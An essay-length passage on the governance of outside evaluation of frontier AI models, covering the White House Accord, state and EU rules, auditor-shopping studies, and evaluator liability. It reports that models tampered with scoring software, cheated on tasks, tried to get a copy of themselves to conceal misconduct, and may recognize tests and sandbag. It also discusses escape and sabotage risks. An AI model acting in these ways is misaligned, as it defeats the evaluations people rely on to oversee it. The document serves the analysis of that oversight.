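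Someone who reads a favorable report may not know whether the developer dropped an earlier evaluator. Brundage and colleagues note that when developers share non-public information with outsiders, they typically do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors. Those terms would also have to cover what the auditor examines, because a developer can keep the same evaluator and narrow its assignment, as Apollo Research reported that OpenAI had done.

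A company can bypass an outside evaluator for a time by deploying a new model internally. Its staff may use the model for months to write code and run experiments before an outsider sees it. A test just before release is early enough to address misuse by criminals, but not the risk that the model will escape or sabotage the company's research, which starts with internal use. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so from a test environment.

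### The White House Accord and its December deadline

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess it. A committee of the board should receive reports from all of them and ensure the company fixes any problems.

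The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". But the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026).

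The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* commits the companies to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31. They will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by January 31, 2027, to review compliance. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31, then release a model in January before the auditor had found anything.

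The Accord makes it more embarrassing for a company to have no outside reviewer, but it lets the company choose the reviewer. The reviewer's job is also unclear. The September text describes someone who assesses whether a company's controls work, while the December statement describes someone who monitors model safety. An auditor who only assesses controls could confirm that an alarm system works without testing whether the model can help build a weapon.

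The Accord is more useful for internal deployment than a rule about release. Its controls apply during training, so an auditor assessing them would have a reason to examine models before their public release. The company could still use those models during the assessment.

In May 2026 the US government announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that give it access to new models for testing before release (CGTN, 2026). This testing happens early enough for a gatekeeper to block a public release, and a developer cannot replace the government with a more lenient tester as easily as it could replace a contractor. But an agreement to provide access doesn't make the government's approval a condition of release.

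### California and New York require disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that they must publish a report by the time they deploy a new frontier model. The report must summarize their risk assessments and how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used no third-party evaluators can comply by saying so.

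Disclosure makes it harder for developers to hide that they skipped a test, but it may not reveal that they changed testers. Suppose a developer gives one evaluator two weeks with a model, dislikes the evaluator's early findings, and gives another evaluator a month. A short summary could mention the second evaluator and describe the first only vaguely. A stricter rule could require developers to list every outside evaluation they started, including those they ended early.

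An earlier draft of California's law would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis. The audits would have begun only in 2030, to give a young industry time to grow. The final law, the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), has no such requirement and instead declares an intent to create more transparency. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that, without outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

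New York followed a similar path. In his memo introducing the RAISE Act, Assemblymember Alex Bores said AI labs should have a third party review their safety plans, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has sections on transparency, reporting and violations, but none on audits. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), developers must publish a transparency report by the time of deployment. Large developers must state in the report the extent of any outside evaluation, as in California.

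A bill introduced in the New York Senate in May 2026, *Require AI Safety Audits* (2026), would add outside verification that developers comply with the state's safety rules. It was referred to the internet and technology committee.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify.

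The developer picks the auditor and may pay it, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and neither party can have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must be competent and have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer can restrict note-taking and copying, require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, and impose confidentiality.

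The audit covers compliance with the act's main section, which requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor does not have to test any model. The plan must cover how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the act sets no minimum amount of outside testing. A developer could do most of its testing in-house and still pass the audit.

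The audit may also come long after a release. Suppose an auditor reports every March, and in May 2028 a developer releases a model without a safeguard it had promised in its plan. The auditor might describe the failure in March 2029. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report, so the public might learn of the problem about 11 months after release. Nothing in the main section would let the auditor hold back the model in the meantime.

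The state attorney general can penalize violations by up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A model earning $100 million a month, as in the earlier example, brings in about $3.3 million a day, so the threat of a fine alone is unlikely to delay a launch. But the audit could give the attorney general evidence that a California official would have to find without an audit.

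The rules on pay stop a developer from offering a bonus for a good report, but the developer can still hire a different auditor next year, which gives the current one a subtler incentive to report favorably. US securities rules address a similar problem by requiring a public company that changes its financial auditor to promptly disclose the change and certain disagreements with the auditor. The former auditor must then state whether it agrees with the company's account. The main section of the Illinois act has no such rule for AI auditors.

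The Illinois General Assembly defined "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so using a model only inside the developer's company does not trigger a transparency report. But the developer's plan must cover risks from internal use, and the developer must normally send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months. An auditor can check whether the developer followed that part of the plan, but the developer doesn't have to wait for the auditor before using the model.

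The act's one real gate is a filing requirement. From January 1, 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement covers such things as the company's identity, addresses and major owners. The legislature could have made a favorable audit a condition in the same way but did not.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill that Weil criticized, would require annual compliance audits of large developers. Licensed organizations would also assess whether catastrophic risk was being kept acceptable by the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The government would have to revoke an assessor's license if models the assessor had verified fell short. The assessor could keep its license if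 it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This is a sensible way to treat an evaluator without a veto, because it penalizes the evaluator for missing a problem but not for the developer's refusal to act.

### Europe's product checks and its code for large models

Of the rules considered here, only the European Union's let an outside reviewer keep an AI product off the market. They cover few high-risk systems, because the AI Act lets most makers assess their own systems. The Act also keeps the outside checks that EU law already requires for products such as certain medical devices.

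When a company needs a notified body's certificate, the AI Act makes switching harder. The company can usually choose any authorized body, but must declare that it hasn't submitted the same application to another one. A company refused by one body can still apply to another, but the second can learn about the refusal because notified bodies must tell one another about certificates they have refused. These rules would be easy to apply to frontier models.

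The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to public health, safety or society, but it does not currently require a notified body to approve the models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025.

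Under the code's safety chapter, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. A developer can go without an outside evaluator in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as another model that meets the code's conditions for comparison. The second is when the developer searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. In that second case, the developer must take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

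The second exemption is understandable, because a developer should not have to stop work when nobody can test its model. But a developer could also fail to find evaluators because it offered too little time, money or access. The code limits this risk by requiring the developer to justify the absence of outside evaluators in its report to the EU's AI Office. The AI Office could examine the terms the developer offered and be skeptical of the exemption if well-qualified evaluators had rejected them.

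The developer normally has to complete the full risk assessment before putting the model on the market, so outside testing should come before release, though it can come after internal use has begun. An unfavorable result does not automatically stop the release, because the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Commission can separately evaluate a model, including through independent experts it appoints, and can order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. An outside evaluator does not have these powers, but its report could lead the Commission to use them.

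| Rule | Outside review required? | Who picks the reviewer? | Before release? | Does a bad result block release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Pledged, but not legally required | Developer | Not necessarily | No |
| California SB 53 | No; large developers disclose the extent of any outside evaluation | Developer, if it uses one | The disclosure is due by release | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No; similar disclosure | Developer, if it uses one | The disclosure is due by release | No |
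| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, annually from 2028 | Developer | Not necessarily | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Only in a few cases | Usually the company, from authorized bodies | Yes, where required | Yes, where required |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Yes for signatories, with two exemptions | Developer | Generally yes | Not automatically; the Commission can intervene separately |

### What happens when companies choose their own auditors

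The developer picks the reviewer under every rule in the table that applies to frontier models. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution control in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required certain polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment, described in their 2013 paper *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

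The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group hired auditors as before. In the other, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but independent measurements found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Incentives seem to explain more of this than competence, because the same auditors reported more truthfully under the new system than under the old one. Plants also reduced their pollution, and the heaviest polluters made the largest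 cuts.

This is strong evidence against relying on a mandate alone, because plants in both groups had to be audited. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment, the central fund, and the repeat measurements each contributed to the improvement.

Random assignment would be hard to copy for frontier models. Gujarat had many auditors who could do roughly the same work. If only three organizations can test a model for deception, and one has a conflict of interest, the draw would be between two. Central payment and repeat tests don't require many evaluators. A second team could rerun a sample of the first team's tests on the same version of a model. That would expose false scores, but it would be less useful where two honest teams could interpret the evidence differently, as with METR's judgment about rogue deployments.

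Even a truthful audit needs someone to act on it. Gujarat's regulator could penalize plants that exceeded pollution limits, and the plants with the most reason to fear the regulator made most of the cuts in pollution. A truthful report that a model is dangerous may have less effect on a developer if releasing the model is legal.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct*, also published in 2013, addresses the freedom to switch more directly. Victor Manuel Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York State, where drivers must have their cars tested but can choose the facility. A driver whose car fails may have to pay for repairs, so a lenient inspector helps the driver but exposes the public to more pollution.

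Facilities with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The study also found evidence that new facilities used leniency to enter the market, where rules restricted price competition. The study was not an experiment, so areas with many facilities may have differed in other ways that affected pass rates. But the loss of customers whose cars failed fits the explanation that inspectors were lenient to keep business.

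The market for frontier evaluation is very different from the one for vehicle inspection. A driver can find another garage in an afternoon, but a developer may need weeks to give a new evaluator secure access and explain how the model works. The developer may also want to know about a fault, because an escaped model can damage the company itself. And because few evaluators are qualified, they face less of the competition that seems to have made vehicle inspectors lenient.

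But an evaluator depends far more on each developer than a garage does on each driver. An inspector who fails an honest customer loses one fee, while the evaluator with six clients in the earlier example could lose a sixth of its income. The finding about new facilities also supports Langenbucher's worry about lenient start-ups. That worry will matter more if the Accord and the Illinois law bring many new firms into AI auditing.

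### A hiring-algorithm law that employers could avoid

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when companies decide whether an audit law applies to them. Since July 2023, the city has required employers to get a yearly independent bias audit of any automated tool they use to make or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The law sets no maximum level of bias, so an employer may keep using a tool after a bad result unless that breaks ordinary discrimination law.

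For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers for compliance. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices from 13, each under 5% of the total.

These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and the law gave the rest a lot of freedom to decide that it didn't cover theirs. An employer could decide, for example, that its software played only a small part in a recruiter's decision. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell a company that ignored the law from one that had no duty to follow it. Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb for acceptable differences between groups. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have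 stopped using their tools or decided that the law didn't apply.

The city did little to check whether companies complied. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

Frontier developers would find it harder to disappear in this way. There are so few large ones that a regulator could easily contact them all, journalists follow their releases closely, and the state laws apply to companies above fairly clear thresholds.

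But developers keep some of that freedom. The three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, so a developer that learned to build an equally dangerous model with less computing could fall outside them. The developer also initially decides whether it has "substantially modified" a model and so owes a new transparency report. Under the EU code, it initially decides whether a new model is similar enough to a safe one to skip outside testing. The AI Office can review that decision, but probably not before every launch.

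New York City's experience also supports requiring companies to file something even when they think no audit is necessary. The EU code comes close by requiring companies to justify not having outside evaluators. If the city had required employers to explain why their hiring tools were exempt, Wright and colleagues could have told noncompliance from genuine exemption much more easily.

### When a shortage of testers helps

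Few organizations can test frontier models well, and developers often use the same ones. METR, for example, works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow rapidly without a loss of quality, which is difficult because many people with the right skills work for developers. Six companies are due to hire auditors at about the same time, by the end of December.

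A shortage of qualified evaluators would give them more power over developers if the law required their approval. Suppose a developer needed a favorable report on biological risks and only three organizations were qualified to write one. If one refused, the developer would have to persuade one of the other two, which might be busy for months and would probably want to know why the first had refused. The delay alone might cost more than fixing the problem. With thirty qualified evaluators, the developer could find another within days.

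Where testing is voluntary, the shortage gives an evaluator much less power, because the developer can withdraw access without having to find a replacement. Adan and colleagues count free use of a model among the resources that a provider can withdraw at will, which gives an evaluator another reason to stay on good terms with developers.

A developer that drops a good evaluator still loses information and perhaps some credibility. But a company in a hurry to release a dangerous model, the main concern of Kraakman's theory, may value that information least.

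A shortage of auditors can also weaken a mandate before it takes effect. California's draft delayed audits until 2030 because there were too few auditors, and the EU code excuses a developer that cannot find one. Lawmakers could instead let less qualified firms do the work. A large accounting firm may be able to check whether a developer followed its own written plan, as the Illinois law requires, but not whether the developer's model could help someone make a pathogen. A developer could then hire such a firm and avoid the evaluators most likely to find the danger.

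If a public body chose the evaluator and guaranteed its access for a fixed period, the developer could dispute the findings but could not end the test because it disliked them. The Illinois law gives auditors access to what they need, but the developer chooses the auditor.

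## Whether evaluators can detect the danger at reasonable cost

Kraakman's last condition is that the law can induce gatekeepers to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. Releasing a very dangerous model may be legal, so lawmakers would first have to decide what they want an AI evaluator to find.

### What counts as misconduct

A developer can break a law, break its own published commitments, or misstate its test results. It can also do none of these and still release a model that is too dangerous.

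Breaches of law, broken commitments and false statements give an evaluator something definite to check. For example, an evaluator can compare two dates to see whether a developer met California's deadline for its transparency report. If a developer has promised that its model will refuse to help with cyberattacks, the evaluator can ask the model for that help and see whether it refuses. If the developer has published a score, the evaluator can ask for the records behind it or rerun the test. This work may be slow, and a determined developer could falsify its records, but the questions already have answers when the evaluator asks them.

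To decide whether a model is too dangerous, an evaluator has to forecast how much harm it would do. That depends on who will use the model, whether its safeguards will hold against people who have months to attack them, and how well hospitals and banks will defend themselves. The evaluator also has to know how much risk is acceptable, which no test can measure. Later events may not show whether the forecast was good. If an evaluator put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and one then happened, the estimate may have been wrong, or it may have been right and an unlikely event occurred.

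Checking whether a developer broke the law can also require a forecast if courts adopt Ramakrishnan's reading of negligence law, under which releasing a model can itself be careless. Checking whether a developer kept a promise not to release a model above some danger threshold can require one too, because the evaluator has to measure the danger first.

A legislature could make detection much easier by defining misconduct as only clear breaches and false statements. But then an honest developer with a weak safety policy would commit no misconduct by releasing a model that helped someone start an epidemic, the kind of release people most want a gatekeeper to stop.

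### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

METR's May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows how much the definition matters. METR found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but agreed with the claim based on other evidence.

Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests could no longer show what it couldn't do. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", which covered any probability below 50%, so the survey could not distinguish staff who thought the chance was 40% from staff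 who thought it was 0.1%.

Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five, but METR describes no similar follow-up with the people whose answers implied low risk. Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR treated this as a significant problem.

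METR found the error because it had access to nonpublic material. On March 6, Anthropic gave a small METR team a confidential document about the evidence behind the report. The document included an internal review, some results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research, the survey questions, and details of the follow-up. METR also used material from an earlier review, including Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. But it received only summaries of the conversations with the five employees. METR sent Anthropic its finished reviews on April 27, about seven weeks after it started.

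In those seven weeks, METR found a misstatement and several weaknesses in the reasoning, but it could not settle the forecast from Anthropic's evidence alone. It also relied on its own tests and on the fact that, months after the model's public release, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating an important field of research. METR said it lacked the expertise to investigate Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity.

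Suppose METR had been legally required to refuse to approve misconduct. If misconduct meant releasing a model without an adequate safety argument, METR should have refused, but if it meant releasing a model that was too dangerous, METR should have approved, at least once it had the later evidence. METR could have been liable for either decision, depending on how the law defined misconduct.

### Time, access and staff

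The review mostly examined documents. To find out what a model can do, an evaluator also needs the model itself. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what evaluators need from a developer into access to the model, information about it, and time.

Testers with black-box access can only send the model requests and read its responses. They may find a dangerous ability this way, but they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible requests. Grey-box access gives them a partial view of the model's internal workings and may let them train it further on their own examples, which can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. With white-box access, they can examine and alter the model's internal activity directly. Charnock and colleagues argue that more of one kind of access does not make up for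 a lack of another. For example, testers with only black-box access to the model may never find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave, even if they have all the training data.

Information about a model helps evaluators interpret its test results. If a model fails to explain how to grow a pathogen, it may lack the ability, or its developer may have trained it to refuse. Evaluators can tell these apart more easily if they know what the training data contained, what safeguards are active, and how the model performed in the developer's own tests.

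The European Union's code for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but developers often give evaluators much less. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In a week or two, testers can run existing benchmarks and try common ways around the safeguards, but they usually cannot design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong.

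Giving an evaluator more time probably costs the developer more in delayed release than in fees. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. If a model would earn $100 million a month until a newer one replaced it on a fixed date, holding it back for 20 business days would cost the developer about $90 million. Outside testing can overlap with the developer's own final tests, which avoids much of the delay. But the developer may still be changing the model then, so the evaluator may test a different version from the one the public receives.

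More access also creates security risks. A careless or dishonest tester could leak a way around the safeguards, or learn enough to copy part of the model. Charnock and colleagues think developers can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, limiting what each tester can see, and recording what testers do. Banks and nuclear plants have long let inspectors see sensitive material under similar precautions. The effort and remaining risk seem reasonable for a model that might help cause a catastrophe, but less so for a minor update to a model testers already know well.

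### How access has changed since o3

METR's April 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 was one of the short tests that developers then allowed. According to OpenAI's system card, it lasted 15 days and covered earlier versions of o3 and a smaller model. OpenAI shared only some of its internal results. METR still caught o3 trying to cheat in about 1% of its task attempts. In one exercise, which asked o3 to make a piece of code run faster, the model successfully tampered with the scoring software in 5 of 24 runs.

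Access then improved. When METR tested GPT-5 that summer, it used AI to search the model's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) called this a big step forward. In early 2026, four developers gave METR their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning for its study of rogue deployments. By June, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a version without the usual safeguards and told METR about times the model had misbehaved inside the company. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic followed in October.

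Even with better access, METR did not get a reliable estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating.

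| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

METR said that none of these numbers was a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's policy, based on OpenAI's other test scores and the long-term trend in AI progress. This is a reasonable way to forecast, but it is like estimating a company's profits from those of its competitors because the auditor can't read its accounts. A longer test with the same tasks might have narrowed the range a little. To narrow it much, METR would probably have needed harder tasks and better ways to prevent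 cheating, which take time and skilled people to build.

### Safeguards that testers could not see

A developer can also weaken a test by hiding what its safeguards are doing. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. In one paragraph of the 319-page system card, Anthropic disclosed that when the model detected a request for help with building frontier AI, such as the infrastructure for training large models, it would give a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user (Goldman 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Users therefore had no way to know when the safeguard was operating.

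Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, complained that month that the undisclosed filters left testers unable to tell a model's failure from a block. If Fable 5 wrote poor code for training another model, the model might have been unable to do better, or the safeguard might have stopped it. A tester who mistook a block for inability could report that the model posed little risk of speeding up AI research when the risk was substantial. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic. But evaluators who study automated AI research ask for this kind of help far more often than ordinary users do, so the safeguard could have affected a much larger share of their tests.

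Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day. It apologized, called the hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff", and said it would make the safeguard visible. In a fuller explanation reproduced by Willison (2026), the company said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making it robust enough takes time. Anthropic had thought an invisible one could be narrower and would let it release the model sooner with few false alarms. Under the new policy, the older Claude Opus 4.8 would openly answer the flagged requests, and developers using Anthropic's programming interface would receive a reason for any refusal.

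Visible safeguards still complicate testing. *The Batch*'s *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused some of the graduate-level science questions it was given by the testing company Vals AI. The combined score was about 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, but Fable 5 scored about 56% when each refusal counted as a failure. Because Vals AI knew about the refusals, it could publish both results, and readers could choose the one that suited their purpose.

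An evaluator needs to test the model both with and without its safeguards. Testing with safeguards shows what most users can get from the model, while testing without them gives a better idea of what a thief or a skilled attacker could do with it. A legislature that made evaluators liable for missed dangers would have to require developers to provide both versions and disclose every active filter. Otherwise a careful evaluator could still mistake the effect of a filter for a limit on what the model can do.

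### Models that recognize a test

Even with every filter switched off, a tester may see misleading behavior, because a model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. For example, the task may look artificial, or the files around it may be unusually tidy. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of both detecting tests and deception could behave well during an evaluation and differently after release. It could also deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous skill.

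A hypothetical example shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose 100 out of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test exposes 90 of these and passes every safe model. The test passes 10 dangerous models and 900 safe ones, so a model that passes has about a 1.1% chance of being dangerous. Now suppose half of the dangerous models recognize the test and behave well during it. The test then exposes only 45 dangerous models and passes 55, so a model that passes has about a 5.8% chance of being dangerous. A pass looks the same in both cases, so the evaluator may not know which chance applies. Repeating the test does not help if the model recognizes it every time.

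GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment while METR was evaluating it. In the incidents OpenAI disclosed, the model had also tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR nevertheless found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. So an evaluator cannot simply treat a drop in observed misbehavior as evidence that a model is safer.

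Evaluators can make tests more realistic and read the model's reasoning for signs that it has recognized a test. With white-box access, they can also alter the model's internal activity during a test, which matters because a model may recognize a test without writing anything about it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes going beyond tests to examine a developer's internal incidents and whether its agents could get away with causing serious harm. METR thinks a traditional test before release cannot show whether a model has merely become better at avoiding the developer's monitoring.

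Financial auditors face a similar problem when managers prepare a false set of books for them. But the true figures usually exist somewhere, and an unusually thorough auditor might find them, whereas nobody has a record of how a model will behave after its release.

### What a court would have to decide

Under a negligence rule, a court would need a standard of competent testing, and the field has only parts of one.

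AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, is a possible starting point. As Adan and colleagues summarize it, evaluators need at least to be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally to have access to its internal workings. They also need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over their methods and how they present the results. The European code adds its 20 business days. But Charnock and colleagues point out that neither document explains concretely when an evaluator needs a particular kind of access. A court would still have to decide, for example, whether a competent evaluator would have insisted on training the model further before declaring it safe.

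Courts often look at what other professionals do. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association, has described its member companies' practices for using outside assessors. But these companies are the ones being tested, and a court might reasonably hesitate to let them decide how carefully outsiders should examine them. If developers usually allowed assessors only a week, ordinary practice would also be a poor guide to how long a good test takes.

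*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) finds, as Langenbucher does, that AI auditing lacks the settled methods of financial auditing, and it also blames developers' poor documentation. At a 2024 workshop, the researcher Deb Raji said that AI auditors also had little protection against retaliation (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). The US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two governments' testing institutes, described their evaluation of OpenAI's o1 as partial and its findings as preliminary.

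A court could still recognize some careless work without a complete standard. An evaluator would be careless if it tested the wrong version of a model, ignored reasoning the developer had supplied, or claimed more than its results supported. If METR had reported the 11.3-hour estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol without mentioning the cheating, readers would have had good reason to complain. A sensible rule would also account for the evaluator's access. A tester with one week and black-box access should not have to find what only white-box testing could reveal, but it should tell readers what it could not check.

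Strict liability would spare the court this argument about competence, but it would also affect how much testing an evaluator does. Suppose an evaluator has a 2% chance of owing $50 million after its usual tests, an expected cost of $1 million. If it spends $200,000 on extra tests, the chance falls to 1.5% and the expected cost to $750,000. The evaluator will run the extra tests because they cost less than the $250,000 they save. But if no available test can reduce the risk further, it still expects to pay $750,000 for dangers that nobody could have found.

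A negligence rule that required the extra tests could produce the same testing without the remaining charge. Strict liability has an advantage if courts set the standard too low, because the evaluator still has a reason to test beyond it. It could also encourage evaluators to invent better tests, although they would need money to develop them and developers' cooperation to try them out.

Some dangers are unknown even to the developer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model the company had trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. Suppose one outside evaluator had approved the model before anyone knew about these failures, and another had approved it later without running the new tests. A negligence rule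 could excuse the first and penalize the second, but under strict liability both would owe the same damages.

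## What liability does to an evaluator that can be bypassed

Liability for missed dangers affects both what an evaluator charges and how carefully it tests. *Gatekeeper Liability* (Hamdani 2003) analyzes both effects. A gatekeeper that expects to pay for some of its clients' misconduct raises its fee to cover the cost. If it cannot tell wrongdoers from honest clients, it has to charge everyone for the average risk, and the higher fee may drive away only the law-abiding clients. But liability also gives the gatekeeper more reason to monitor its clients and stop their misconduct.

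Langenbucher draws three possible outcomes from Hamdani's analysis. The honest clients may leave while the wrongdoers stay, the whole market may collapse, or nothing may change. The examples below use invented numbers to show how each can happen. A gatekeeper has nine honest clients and one planning a fraud, for which the gatekeeper will owe $100 million. It cannot tell which client is dishonest, so it adds $10 million to every bill.

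| Value of the service to each honest client | Value of the fraud to the dishonest client | Who stays |
|---|---|---|
| $15 million | $30 million | All ten clients |
| $8 million | $30 million | Nobody. The honest clients leave, the last client's fee rises to $100 million, and it leaves too |
| $8 million | $150 million | Only the dishonest client |

Langenbucher quotes Hamdani's definition of gatekeepers as parties that provide something clients need to enter a market or carry on an activity. A client that won't pay the gatekeeper's fee has to give up the activity, so a market collapse at least prevents the fraud. But a developer that won't pay a voluntary evaluator can still release its model.

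### A voluntary test

Suppose a developer values an outside report at $5 million because it reassures customers and finds faults. The evaluator charges $2 million for the test, exactly what the test costs it to run. Five in every 100 models like the developer's would each cause $1 billion of harm if not fixed. The evaluator detects four of the five and the developer fixes them, which leaves a 1% chance that the evaluator misses a danger and the harm occurs.

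If a legislature makes the evaluator strictly liable, the evaluator's expected payment is 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million. The fee rises to $12 million for a report worth $5 million, so the developer drops the test. Expected harm then rises from $10 million per model to $50 million, because nobody catches the four dangerous models that the evaluator would have found. Victims don't gain from the liability rule, since they have no evaluator to sue.

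The developer's decision is bad for society because the test prevents $40 million of expected harm, mostly to other people, while the developer counts only its own $5 million benefit. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, describe a similar gap at online platforms, which may have no financial reason to avoid harming people outside their networks.

Hamdani's monitoring effect could keep developers from bypassing the test, but only if better testing were cheap. If the evaluator spent another $1 million on testing, it would have to raise its detection rate from 80% to 96% to keep the fee down to $5 million. Few frontier evaluators could promise that rate, given how much trouble METR had measuring GPT-5.6 Sol.

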